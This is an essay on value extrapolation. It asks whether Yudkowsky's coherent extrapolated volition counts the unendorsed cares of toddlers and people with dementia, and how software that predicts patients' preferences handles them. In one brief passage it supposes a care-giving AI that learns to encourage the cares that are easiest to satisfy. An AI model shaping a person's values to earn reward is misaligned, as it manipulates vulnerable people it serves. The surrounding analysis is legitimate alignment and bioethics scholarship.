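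Children learn to manage a desire a little earlier. In 1983 Harriet and Walter Mischel asked children of various ages how best to wait for a treat. Four-year-olds often preferred to leave the treat in view, which makes waiting harder. By about the end of their fifth year, children began to understand that it is better to cover it. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that children want their desires to change. A child who covers a marshmallow may only want to get the second one, and not mind how much she wants the first.

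In a 2016 study, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom told children and adults about two characters who both do the right thing, one without temptation and the other after overcoming a wish to do wrong. Adults thought better of the character who had overcome temptation, but children aged three to eight preferred the one who had never felt it. Even three-year-olds could therefore take an undesirable desire into account and think it better not to have it, at least in a story about someone else. Frankfurt could say that second-order volitions begin here, although judging a character in a story is easier than noticing a desire of one's own.

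These experiments suggest that children are concerned for others by about 18 months, feel guilty about their actions by age three, and begin to manage their desires at around five. This fits Franklin-Hall and Jaworska's claim that caring develops before reflection. The gap could be shorter than it looks, because children can show concern by fetching a dropped peg, whereas most tests of reflection require them to answer questions. Each experiment also involved different children, so a proper test of the claim would need to follow the same children for several years, recording whom they worry about and what they do for them, and testing at each age whether they can tell which of their own desires they would rather not have.

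## Does value extrapolation leave these people's wishes out?

A two-year-old may care about her brother but have no attitude toward her own desires. A few clauses in the essay that proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) determine whether anything of hers could serve as a starting point for the extrapolation.

### Fred's diamond and Fred's hatred

Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that gave people what they asked for would give Fred an empty box. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to work from humanity's volitions instead, and to act where those volitions agree. Nobody has built such a system. In Arbital's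 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, he calls it far too challenging for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI.

To find someone's volition, the AI would make a detailed model of her mind and change the model, leaving her actual mind as it was. Yudkowsky imagines giving a person new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and "were more the people we wished we were".

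He explains this last condition with another example, in which Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but an AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Fred has a desire that he would like to be without.

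Under a further clause, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they wish it to. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that Fred's volition should include only the desires Fred would want it to include. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what his volition favours.

These two clauses could have opposite effects on someone who has no attitudes about her own desires. If the two-year-old has no idea what kind of person she would like to be, the AI has nothing to change under the condition about being more the people we wished we were, so it still includes her concern for her brother. But the rule about including only the desires people want included might remove that concern, because she has never wanted anyone to include it.

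### Infants and people with Alzheimer's

Yudkowsky mentions people like her when he explains why the AI should start from humanity's collective volition instead of extrapolating each person's wishes separately. If the AI extrapolated infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's purely as individuals, he writes, their volitions might be too simple, morally and socially, to include a wish for rescue as the other 95% of humanity would understand it. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, though her parents want that for her. An AI that developed only what was already in her mind might turn her into a superhuman infant.

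Another of his reasons for starting from the collective was that the AI could then switch to giving each individual control over her own life, if humanity's shared volition favoured that. If it started with separate individuals, nobody would have the power to change the rules for everyone, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how humanity should treat infants. He says a later civilization might let them go their own way, or it might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become.

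The passage explains the danger for infants quite well but does little more than mention people with Alzheimer's. A six-month-old has no lasting concerns yet, whereas Doris wants Debbie to be happy. The passage also discusses wishes that these people might lack, such as a wish for a cure. Doris may not understand that she is ill, so other people may have to want the cure for her, but that is no reason to ignore the wishes she does have.

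### The exclusion argument

Someone who thinks that CEV wrongly leaves these people out could argue as follows:

1. CEV takes a desire into account only if the person who has it endorses it.
2. Some young children and people with dementia endorse none of their desires.
3. They nevertheless care about people and things.
4. These cares are values of their own.
5. A procedure that ignores a person's values does not extrapolate her volition.
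6. So CEV does not extrapolate the volitions of these people.

Premise 2 is true of fewer people than one might expect. Doris is grateful for her bond with Debbie, and many three-year-olds show guilt, which may involve some attitude to their own motives. Perhaps only toddlers and people with fairly advanced dementia endorse nothing. But the argument also applies to people who endorse only some of their desires. If a patient endorses her love of singing but has never considered her love for her sister, a procedure that counted only endorsed desires would leave out her love for her sister.

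This weaker version of the premise is also true of most healthy adults, who have never asked themselves whether they approve of loving their children. A procedure that dropped all such attachments would be useless to everybody. Yudkowsky probably didn't intend that, so premise 1 may not describe his proposal correctly.

The evidence for premise 3 is good for children from about eighteen months and for some patients with dementia, though nobody knows how many. Premise 4 is Jaworska's claim, and a follower of Frankfurt would reject it. He could still think it unkind for an AI to disregard a toddler's love for her brother, but he wouldn't think the AI had misrepresented what she values.

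Premise 5 is too strong. Fred's hatred may have lasted for years and shaped many of his feelings, so on Helm's account he might well care about seeing Steve suffer. Yudkowsky is still right to leave the murder out. A father who wishes he cared less about his son might also prefer an AI not to act on his concern, even though it is his own. In both cases something else in the man's mind counts against the attitude, but nothing in the two-year-old's mind counts against her concern for her brother. So the premise should say that a procedure fails to extrapolate someone's volition if it drops her values for no reason that comes from her.

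Yudkowsky has reason to accept this version. He points out that calling a process volition-extrapolating doesn't make it so, and imagines a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads Fred's wishes from the plant's waving leaves. A program that treated the girl as if she cared about nothing would not be much better. With premises 2 and 5 revised this way, the argument depends mainly on Jaworska's claim and on whether CEV requires endorsement.

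### Irene's four wishes

There are at least three ways to understand the rule that someone's volition should include only what she would want it to include. The AI could count a desire only if she already approves of it. It could count every desire she does not reject. Or it could model how she would judge each desire if she knew more and were able to reflect.

Suppose Irene is 81, has moderate Alzheimer's and lives in the same care home as her sister Peggy. They didn't speak for twenty years because Peggy kept the money from the sale of their mother's house, but Irene has forgotten the quarrel. Every evening she checks that Peggy has a blanket, and she frets when Peggy misses a meal, but she has no opinion about her concern for Peggy. She often wants a second pudding. She also wants to hit a man who takes her chair, but she is ashamed of this and says she wishes she weren't like that. She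 wants to sing in the home's choir too, and is glad she still wants to, because some of the other residents have lost interest in everything.

| Irene's wish | Her attitude to it | Entry test | Veto | Improved self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peggy should be warm and fed | None | Left out | Counted | Depends on whether a reflective Irene would forgive Peggy |
| A second pudding | None | Left out | Counted | Probably counts for little |
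| To hit the man in her chair | Ashamed of it | Left out | Left out | Almost certainly left out |
| To sing in the choir | Glad of it | Counted | Counted | Probably counted, unless she thought it silly when she was well |

The entry test gives the worst results. It treats Irene's concern for her sister like her wish for pudding. Yudkowsky's word "only" may suggest this interpretation, but hardly anyone could pass the test if the AI applied it literally, because in 2004 almost nobody had an opinion about which of their desires a superintelligence should extrapolate. The AI would have to predict what people would say if someone explained the question to them, so it would no longer be relying on endorsements they have already given.

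Under a veto, a desire is left out only if the person rejects it, so someone who has no attitudes to her own desires loses none of them. Irene's concern for Peggy counts because she has never rejected it. Her wish for pudding counts too, but this does little harm if the AI gives more weight to what matters more to her. Yudkowsky suggests that a wish should count for more when the person supports it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Irene has strong emotions about Peggy, though no philosophy. For young children, the AI would also have to consider how long an emotion lasts, since a toddler may briefly want a biscuit more fiercely than she has ever wanted anything for her brother.

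A more serious problem with the veto is that it protects people from their worst impulses only if they can disown them. Suppose Irene's illness gets worse and she stops being ashamed of wanting to hit the man in her chair. That wish would then become part of her volition. The AI still wouldn't help her hit him, because he and nearly everyone else would object. But Irene would be too ill to be horrified by her wish, so she wouldn't get the protection Fred gets when the AI leaves out a plan that would horrify him.

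### Asking an improved Irene

The best interpretation is that Yudkowsky meant the improved self. Fred rejects the murder only after the AI has imagined him with less hatred. Arbital supports this interpretation too, since it lists "increased reflectivity" as one of the three main ways the AI would improve a person, along with knowing more and considering more arguments. If the AI supplies the reflection, nobody has to be capable of it beforehand. Premise 1 of the exclusion argument is then false, because CEV doesn't require Irene or the two-year-old to have endorsed anything.

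However, the AI has to decide what a reflective Irene would be like. If she knew more, she would presumably know about the money from the house. One could compare this to telling Fred where the diamond is. Irene loves Peggy without knowing what Peggy did, and many people would want to know such a thing about someone they loved.

But telling Irene the fact is different from giving her back the resentment. A nurse could tell her about the house this afternoon, and she might say that it was a long time ago and go to look for the blanket. If so, her concern survives the information. An AI that restored her old way of thinking might get another answer, because the healthy Irene knew the same fact for twenty years and would not pick up the telephone. Doris might also give up her kinder view of Debbie's life with Frances if someone restored her to how she was before her illness. The healthy women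 were less forgiving, and not only because they knew more.

So an AI that consults an improved self doesn't exclude the patient, but it may replace her with someone she no longer is or, in a child's case, with someone the child has never been. Nora, the five-year-old who doesn't want to leave her grandfather, could become any of a great many different women by the age of 55. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and where it is large, he wants the AI to leave people's options open. That is sensible for Nora's future career, but it would be strange to conclude that her volition about her grandfather is indefinite when she has very definite wishes about him now.

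Modeling fifty years of growing up makes even less sense for Irene, who is 81 and has Alzheimer's. The AI would have to remove the disease from its model of her before it could ask the model anything difficult. It would then act on the opinions of a woman without Alzheimer's, although Irene herself would still have it.

Yudkowsky also considers an extrapolation's "distance", which is mainly how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is. The distance is short if she would readily agree, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible. Irene can't follow complicated explanations, so almost anything an improved Irene decided after much reflection would be distant from her. He proposed that distance should weaken a volition's power to prevent things more slowly than its power to make them happen. The improved Irene could then object to a plan but would have little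 influence in favour of one. The rule would limit how far the improved Irene could speak for the actual Irene, but it would not give the actual Irene any more say. It may not apply, because he soon decided that rules of this kind need not be part of the initial system.

There is still a reasonable case for consulting improved selves. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, wants an AI to extrapolate the volitions of animals as well as people. Many animals can't reflect on their values, but Moret points out that no human can work out her own extrapolated volition either. The AI has to add abilities to everyone's model, so he sees no reason in principle why it couldn't add them to a squirrel's. If he is right about squirrels, the AI could certainly add them to Irene's and Nora's models too.

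A healthy adult already judges some of her desires, so a version of her with added abilities can judge the rest by standards that grew out of her own. Irene has no such standards for judging her love for Peggy, so the AI would have to get them from her past or from some general idea of how reflective people think. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self", and Irene's current self includes her love for Peggy but not the grudge.

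Arbital comes close to admitting the problem when it notes that increased reflectivity includes some increase in self-control as well as self-knowledge, which raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. For a healthy adult, we might let her considered opinions control her impulses. For Irene, the result depends almost entirely on whether opinions she doesn't have should control her affection. That is largely what Frankfurt and Jaworska disagree about, and a designer who calls reflection an improvement is still taking a side.

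Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has raised a similar objection about humanity as a whole. According to Moret, Yampolskiy thinks that present-day people would not accept the values of vastly improved versions of themselves, so an AI that followed those values would in effect replace humanity. Moret answers that the AI would change only its models, and nobody would cease to exist as a result. He adds that the models' values ought to differ from ours, since we don't want an AI to make today's moral mistakes permanent.

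This answers the worry that CEV would kill people. It doesn't help Irene much, because she could live comfortably for years while the AI recorded a stranger's wishes as hers. The point about moral mistakes doesn't fit her very well either. It would be bad if an AI preserved her desire to hit people, but her love for her sister isn't a prejudice that humanity is likely to outgrow.

### Who gets counted

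Replacing someone's wishes is different from not counting her at all. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates three decisions that designers face if they want an AI to follow a group's views: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum thinks the designers must make these decisions themselves, because an AI can't ask the group about them until someone has decided who is in the group and how to ask.

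CEV includes Irene. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from all humans alive at the time, and the Arbital page still has it start from all existing humans. The page names very young children among the powerless people CEV should include, and gives four reasons: ignoring living people because they are powerless seems like the act of a jerk; the children will be present in the future that the AI shapes; their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them; and including every living person keeps the boundary simple. The page doesn't name people with dementia, but most of these reasons apply to them too. The reason about relatives is weaker than the others because it wouldn't cover a patient who had outlived her family.

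Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made CEV widely known, leaves this question open. Bostrom calls the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates the extrapolation base, and says designers could define it in different ways. He asks whether it should include people with severe dementia, patients in a vegetative state, foetuses and embryos. One option he mentions is to start with the adults alive when the AI is created, then add others if those adults' extrapolated volitions favour it. He doesn't discuss what people with dementia care about or how an AI would extrapolate it.

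Starting with adults would exclude many people. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen. He thinks excluding children is arguably unfair in itself, but may not make an enormous difference as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children. That is probably true for food, safety and schooling, but less true for Nora's wish to stay near her grandfather, because her parents want to move, even though they love her.

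Someone can also have standing and still contribute nothing. If the AI counted only endorsed desires, it could model the two-year-old's mind perfectly, find no desire that she had endorsed, and record an empty volition for her. In Baum's terms, this would be a fault in measurement. It would be harder to notice than a rule that kept children out, because the designers could truthfully say that they had included everyone.

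In either case, the girl's wishes would affect the AI only to the extent that other people wanted it to take notice of them.

### Would other people's wishes protect them?

Yudkowsky expected humanity as a whole to want infants to grow up, and he was surely right. Most people want children and the sick to be safe, and parents want this very strongly. He says that under CEV, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Daughters like Debbie would therefore have more influence than they would in a simple majority vote. Even if Irene's own volition were empty, the AI would be very unlikely to let her starve.

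Extrapolated relatives should also be better informed than real ones. Real carers sometimes underestimate how much things matter to patients, as some did when researchers asked both patients and carers to rate this. In the extrapolation, Irene's daughter would know everything the AI knew, including how Irene feels when Peggy hasn't eaten.

She might still disagree with her mother about what is important. She might know exactly how much Irene loves Peggy and give it little weight if she came to think, as Dworkin did, that a person's earlier convictions should govern her life once she can no longer form new ones. If enough people held that view, the AI could also withhold Rupina's antibiotics. They would see this as protecting her, much as the 95% in Yudkowsky's passage have their own idea of rescue.

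Moret makes the general objection by imagining an AI that extrapolates only men's volitions. After enough reflection, those men might want to treat women as equals, but women's interests would count only as far as men cared about them. Nobody would accept this if the AI could extrapolate everyone. Moret uses the analogy to argue for including animals. The analogy is less alarming when applied to Irene, because people care much more about their mothers than about chickens, and Moret thinks that humans outside the group would fare better than animals. It still shows that expecting the majority to be kind is not a good reason to leave someone out if the AI could include her.

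Whether these wishes count directly could also matter in practice. Suppose the AI could raise children with perfect patience, and most adults came to favor, on balance, letting it do so full-time. Young children might be the only large group that strongly wished to stay with the particular people they love. Their wishes might be enough to stop the plan if they counted directly. Otherwise, the children would have to rely on adults who remembered being four.

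Some recent writers would not rely on volition for this kind of protection. *Position* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" and proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that an AI must respect whatever anyone's extrapolated volition favours. If idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, but an AI with this floor would not. This might affect people with dementia quite often, since carers sometimes tell a widow that her dead husband is at work. One can argue about whether that is wrong, but either way the floor controls how an AI treats the widow without giving her wishes any weight.

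*Positive Alignment* (2026) moves further from CEV. It doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint, and it focuses on many people and institutions with different goals. Under this approach, Irene would not have to compete with an idealized version of herself, but somebody would still have to make sure her goals were among those the AI served. Neither discussion of CEV mentions children or dementia.

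### Can CEV correct its own starting rules?

Yudkowsky never claimed that his first rules would be right. He calls CEV an initial dynamic, a starting procedure good enough to ask people what procedure they would prefer. If humanity's extrapolated volition favoured different rules, the AI would rewrite itself. He says that if he was wrong to let other people's volitions overrule those of infants, the majority would correct his mistake "with no harm done". By the same reasoning, if an entry test wrongly dropped the two-year-old's love for her brother, extrapolated humanity would notice and put it back.

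The AI could make the correction while it was still working out what to do, so nobody would have to wait years for better rules. It would also still have the evidence, because it would know what the girl felt even if her feelings didn't count under its rules.

But only the people whose wishes already counted would decide on the correction. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which came about when men voted for it. That shows that people with power sometimes share it, but not that they can be relied on to do so. Countries where only men could vote at first took a very long time to change.

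The starting rules could also make their own correction less likely. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each of which approves of itself. An AI that began by counting only endorsed desires would consult selves made up of those desires. Asked whether unendorsed cares should count, these selves might say no, as some very reflective philosophers have. Their answer would sound like humanity's considered judgement, but it would partly result from what the AI left out at the start.

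He also refused to write fixed protections into the system. He admits that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and calls this "a real possibility". He doesn't forbid it because he thinks programmers who wrote down ten inalienable rights would get at least three of them wrong. As a safeguard, he suggests that one person, the Last Judge, might look at the outcome and decide whether the AI should go ahead. A judge could easily see that parents were grieving for their lost infants, but would find it much harder to tell from the outcome that the AI had never counted what the infants' older sisters cared about.

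Arbital uses the possibility of later correction as a reason to leave some beings out. It says that the AI should not extrapolate mammals at first, partly because this might make a mistake permanent, whereas people's extrapolated volitions can always add protection for animals later. But the page concedes that the same reasoning would allow programmers to extrapolate only themselves and trust their own improved judgement to include everyone else. It rejects that conclusion on grounds of fairness to other people, including powerless ones. A supporter of CEV who has accepted that future corrections don't justify leaving young children out of the population can't very well use them to justify recording that the children want nothing.

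Counting unendorsed cares might also turn out to be a mistake. If extrapolated humanity agreed with Frankfurt after long reflection, it could correct that mistake too. In the meantime, the AI would have given some weight to an old woman's wish for her sister to have a blanket.

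## Building the idealization on cares instead of endorsement

An AI that took into account Irene's wish for her sister to have a blanket would need a way to make decisions based on wishes like hers. People who decide for patients face the same task. Jaworska gives the example of a man with dementia who badly wants a new truck and doesn't realise that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which he values. She used the example in 1999 and again in *Supported Decision-Making for People with Dementia Should Focus on Their Values* (2021), a commentary she wrote with Winston Chiong.

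Call the man Len, and suppose that the truck would cost most of what he has saved for his grandchildren's education. A surrogate, or an AI with a good model of Len's mind, could start from his cares and take four steps:

1. Find out what Len cares about, as distinct from what he only wants.
2. Correct the false beliefs behind his wishes, but leave his cares alone.
3. Work out what would serve those cares in his circumstances.
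4. If they conflict, favour what matters most to him and look for a partial substitute for the rest.

Nobody asks Len whether he approves of his cares, and his answer might not help much. He might warmly approve of wanting a truck, because he has always thought of himself as a truck man, and have nothing to say about why he loves his grandchildren.

### Len's truck

Len mentions the truck every weekday, when he passes a dealership on the way to his day centre, but never at weekends. He asks about his grandchildren wherever he is, puts banknotes in their birthday cards, and was upset for days when their father lost his job. On Jaworska's account, this pattern of feeling, attention and effort is good evidence that he cares about them. But Len's son shouldn't decide that the truck is a passing want just because it is expensive. If Len had driven trucks for forty years and still polished his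 old one every Saturday, he might care about trucks too.

Len also wrongly believes that his pension will cover the payments. His son can take the shortfall into account even if Len forgets the correction by lunchtime. This idealization changes much less than Yudkowsky's. It adds better information and someone to plan for Len, without giving him a new outlook or replacing his opinions with those of a wiser Len.

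Beliefs and cares can be hard to separate. Suppose a widow waits at the window every afternoon for her dead husband. Telling her the truth might make her grieve again each time, so her carers may just work out for themselves what she would want if she knew. There is then no point in helping her wait, but she still loves him, and she might like to look at photographs of him. The case is harder when a man adores a nurse because he takes her for his sister. If he is still delighted to see her after someone explains who she is, he probably cares about the nurse. If he loses interest, he cares about his sister, and his family should ring her.

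The third step is mostly planning. If Len wants the truck so that he can take the children fishing, his son could hire one for a weekend and drive. Jaworska and Chiong describe similar kinds of help, such as redirecting a person from goals she can't reach to realistic ones that fit her values, or helping her imagine how a choice would turn out.

Len's cares conflict only if he really cares about trucks. His son then has to compare how long each thing has mattered to Len, how much of his feeling depends on it, and what he would lose. The grandchildren affect far more of Len's life. An old engine to tinker with might also give him much of what he wants from a truck, but nothing would replace the savings.

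Jaworska and Chiong think that whoever helps Len should start by persuading and cajoling him, and try to reach a decision with him. If the purchase would undermine what he values and he can't be talked out of it, they think the helper should override him. The helper must act to protect what Len values, not because the purchase is foolish, since judgements about what is reasonable or harmful come from outside his own standpoint. If he had plenty of money and no grandchildren, nobody would have a reason under their test to stop him from buying a truck he would never drive.

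### Substituted judgment and best interests

In law, substituted judgment means trying to decide as the patient would have decided. The fallback, best interests, means choosing what would be good for the patient, which in practice often means general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. Len's son would be using substituted judgment if he asked what his father would have done at sixty, and best interests if he asked whether a truck was safe for a man in his condition. Neither question is quite the same as asking what matters to Len now.

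The law applies the best-interests standard to patients who have never had capacity, because they have made no past decisions from which to reconstruct a choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska warns that this standard can make it seem as if only generic goods are at stake. A child may be unable to understand a medical decision and still have what Jaworska calls the "starting points" of one. For example, a seven-year-old girl who paints every day might need treatment for a tumour in her hand. One treatment would leave her fingers stiff, and the other would mean an extra month in hospital. A surrogate who only counted days in hospital would overlook how much painting matters to her.

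Jaworska thinks a broad version of the best-interests standard can deal with this, since a large part of what is good for anyone is succeeding in what she cares about. Surrogates would then often reason much as they do under substituted judgment, but they wouldn't be recreating the girl's autonomous choice, because she has never been able to make one. For infants, who don't have even the starting points, Jaworska accepts the generic version. Her broad version is the closest thing in existing practice to the four steps, and it suggests that a procedure can give weight to someone's cares without treating the result as her own decision.

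### When helpers shape what a person cares about

In supported decision-making, a person makes her own decision with help from someone she trusts. The approach began with people whose cognitive disabilities are stable. In 2021 the bioethicists Andrew Peterson, Jason Karlawish and Emily Largent extended it to conditions that change over time, including dementia and traumatic brain injury. They acknowledged two gaps in their account. Supporters can influence what a person wants, and it is unclear when they may overrule her decision instead of helping her make it. Jaworska and Chiong propose to fill both gaps by asking what serves the person's values.

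Suppose a nephew who wants his aunt's house spends a month convincing her that the stairs are dangerous. He has supported her well if support only means helping her get what she prefers, but he fails the commentary's test because she cares about her garden and her neighbours and would lose both. The test allows some influence. A supporter could entice her to choose a care home where the staff are better at finding out what residents care about, because this would help her keep her ability to value things.

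A more patient nephew could change what she cares about instead. He might visit daily and withhold her son's messages until, after a year, she loved the nephew and hardly thought about her son. If the test considered only what she cares about now, he would pass it. We can't fail him on the grounds that she never chose her new affection, since healthy people don't choose most of their values either. *The problem of value change* uses this point to defend values that dementia has altered, but it applies to the aunt too, and her love for her nephew may well be her own.

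The better objection is that he destroyed something she cared about in order to get it. So the test should judge an influence by the cares she had before it began. Several people who know her should help describe those cares, especially when one of these people stands to gain. An AI that looked after her all day would need the same restriction. If its designers rewarded it for satisfying her cares, it might learn to encourage the ones that are easy to satisfy, such as her fondness for quiz shows, over her attachment to a son who often cancels his visits.

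### Harmful cares, and conflicts without an answer

Some cares are vicious. A man who has hated his neighbour for thirty years may follow the neighbour's misfortunes as closely as Len follows his grandchildren's lives. On Jaworska's account the hatred could be his own, but nobody has to help him act on it, just as a solicitor needn't help a healthy client ruin someone. Under CEV, other people's wishes would block his, as they would block Irene's wish to hit the man in her chair. Requiring endorsement wouldn't reliably remove the hatred, because some people reflect on their hatreds and find them justified.

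A conflict between two good cares can be harder to settle. Suppose a woman with moderate dementia loves her husband, who lives in the same care home, and her daughter, who is moving abroad and wants to take her along. If she were well, she could think about which of them she most needed to be near, and her conclusion might partly make it true. She can't do that now, and her behaviour may not show that one matters more to her. A surrogate could ask which separation would upset her more, or what she would have said when she was well. If these considerations are evenly balanced, he has to choose for her, and he shouldn't claim that the choice was hers.

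Healthy people also reflect on such conflicts without finding an answer, but they still get to decide. One speaker at the conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) made a related point about software that predicts patients' preferences. The speaker argued that autonomy is valuable partly because people sort through their preferences and so live with integrity, and that a program that satisfied their preferences for them would leave this out. The four steps leave it out too. But a woman who can no longer sort through her preferences has already lost that good, so she doesn't lose it when someone else attends to what she cares about.

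### Software that predicts what patients would want

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program that would use surveys of people of similar age, religion and other characteristics to predict the wishes of patients who can't make their own decisions. Critics said that this would ignore the particular patient's reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, which was still hypothetical. Developers would further train a large language model on one patient's emails, medical records, social media posts or questionnaire answers. The patient's family could then ask the model what the patient would choose.

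They wanted it because relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. Researchers usually test relatives by describing a medical situation, asking the patient what she would want, and separately asking the relative to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. For situations involving cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one of the studies it lists, surrogates predicted more accurately if they had first listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher, which is a much simpler remedy than a P4.

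Early tests of software that predicts patients' preferences have had mixed results. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a study of 1,811 people in Switzerland, in which researchers tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

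Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 adults in Singapore train an agent built on the language model GPT-4o to act as their proxy. The participants considered resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing over what to do. The agent agreed with them 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions. The participants had told the agent their preferences at the start of each round, which makes the agreement less impressive. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* gives the same figure for an early prototype and cites this study, so it isn't a second result.

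*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also tested whether language models could predict a person's decisions from 20 examples of that person's other decisions. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions. Simple models trained on the same examples reached about 82% on one version of the task, so the examples contained the necessary information. This result doesn't count heavily against the P4, because language models have improved a great deal since then and the P4 would rely on further training rather than examples in a prompt.

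The P4 is meant to model a patient's former values rather than her present ones. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, say that it would help surrogates infer what she valued when she was last autonomous. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, keep this aim but add that carers should still ask about a patient's current attitudes, which may be clues to her earlier ones or worth considering in their own right.

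The tests can't show what would happen when the two differ. The Swiss survey sampled the general population and the Singapore study used adults who could still decide for themselves, so neither compared a patient's values before and after dementia. If Rupina's doctors consulted a P4 trained on letters she wrote when she was well, it would probably predict that she would refuse antibiotics. The prediction would be accurate by the P4's own standard, but it wouldn't reflect her fear of dying.

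People's views of an illness can also change once they have it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. It warns that a program might capture what someone thinks about a future condition but not what she will want once she has it. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, AI must not replace a patient's current account if she can take part in the decision. Rupina can say that she is afraid even if she doesn't understand antibiotics.

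*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) proposes software that would suit present cares better. It would search a patient's records and show her own statements word for word, with their dates and context. If the records show what she wanted, her family can read them directly, and if they don't, a P4 will fill the gap with a plausible guess based on other people. The proposal is meant to find out what patients wanted before they lost capacity, but the same search could cover last month's notes. If staff had written down that Irene asked twice on Tuesday whether Peggy had eaten, her daughter could read this and decide what it meant.

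Predictions about present cares would also be easier to check. Nobody can find out for certain what Irene would have chosen when she was well, but a program's prediction that she would fret if Peggy missed lunch could be checked the next time Peggy missed it. Even if the program predicted her reactions correctly, someone would still have to judge whether she was worried about Peggy or just upset by a change in routine. Nobody seems to have tested a system like this on people with dementia.

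Relatives may want to keep control of treatment decisions regardless of what the software models. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients, and 21 liked the idea of a predictor. But a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Many of these surrogates no doubt meant well, but a selfish relative would also want that control.

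### Cares that a child may outgrow

If an AI acted permanently on what Nora cares about at five, it might tie her to concerns she would otherwise have lost by eight. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss a similar problem for software that would predict a young patient's later preferences. Some preferences are self-reinforcing, meaning that someone becomes more likely to prefer whichever option she gets. For example, a boy who likes the violin at five and gets daily lessons may think of himself as a violinist at ten, but without the lessons he might have been just as attached to football.

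But helping a child with what she cares about is different from making sure she goes on caring about it. Nora's parents can take her to see her grandfather this summer and ask again next summer whether she wants to go. An AI could likewise treat her cares as reasons for as long as she has them and prefer choices she can later undo. It wouldn't need to predict what she will care about as an adult, though it would have to notice when her cares changed.

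Respecting a child's wish may even make it easier for her to give it up. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure after treatment for leukaemia, refused a transplant at 12. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. Wilkinson and colleagues, who describe her case, suggest that being allowed to refuse may have given her room to reconsider, and that forcing her might have hardened her opposition. Hannah was much older than Nora and understood what she was refusing, so her case only shows that honouring a present wish needn't make it permanent.

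Some children will never be able to make their own medical decisions, because they have severe cognitive impairments or will die young. Wilkinson and colleagues think it is probably wrong to base decisions about them on predicted preferences. Nobody could check what such a child would have wanted as a competent adult, and a healthy child's development is a poor guide. Wilkinson and colleagues would instead base decisions on the child's best interests, giving some weight to what the child wants and values now. They don't rely on a theory of caring, but the four steps would lead to a similar conclusion.

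### Animals and surrogate voters

If caring is enough for someone's wishes to count in the procedure, a dog that searches the house for a missing companion may qualify. Some people will think this shows the standard is too low. Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, sets it lower still by including the wishes of every sentient being, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. Future beings would count in their own right once they existed, regardless of how much people alive today wanted them to.

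Moret's standard is sentience, so it would cover a newborn, or a patient in the last stage of dementia who feels pain but no longer cares about anything. A procedure based only on cares would leave both out and would need a separate rule to protect them from suffering. But Moret would have the AI act on sentient beings' extrapolated wishes, not their present ones. Suppose a wolf wants to catch a deer that wants to get away. An improved wolf might agree to eat something else, but it is doubtful that its opinion would still be a wolf's. If the AI leaves the wolf's wants as they are, it has to settle the conflict by some standard that neither animal could understand.

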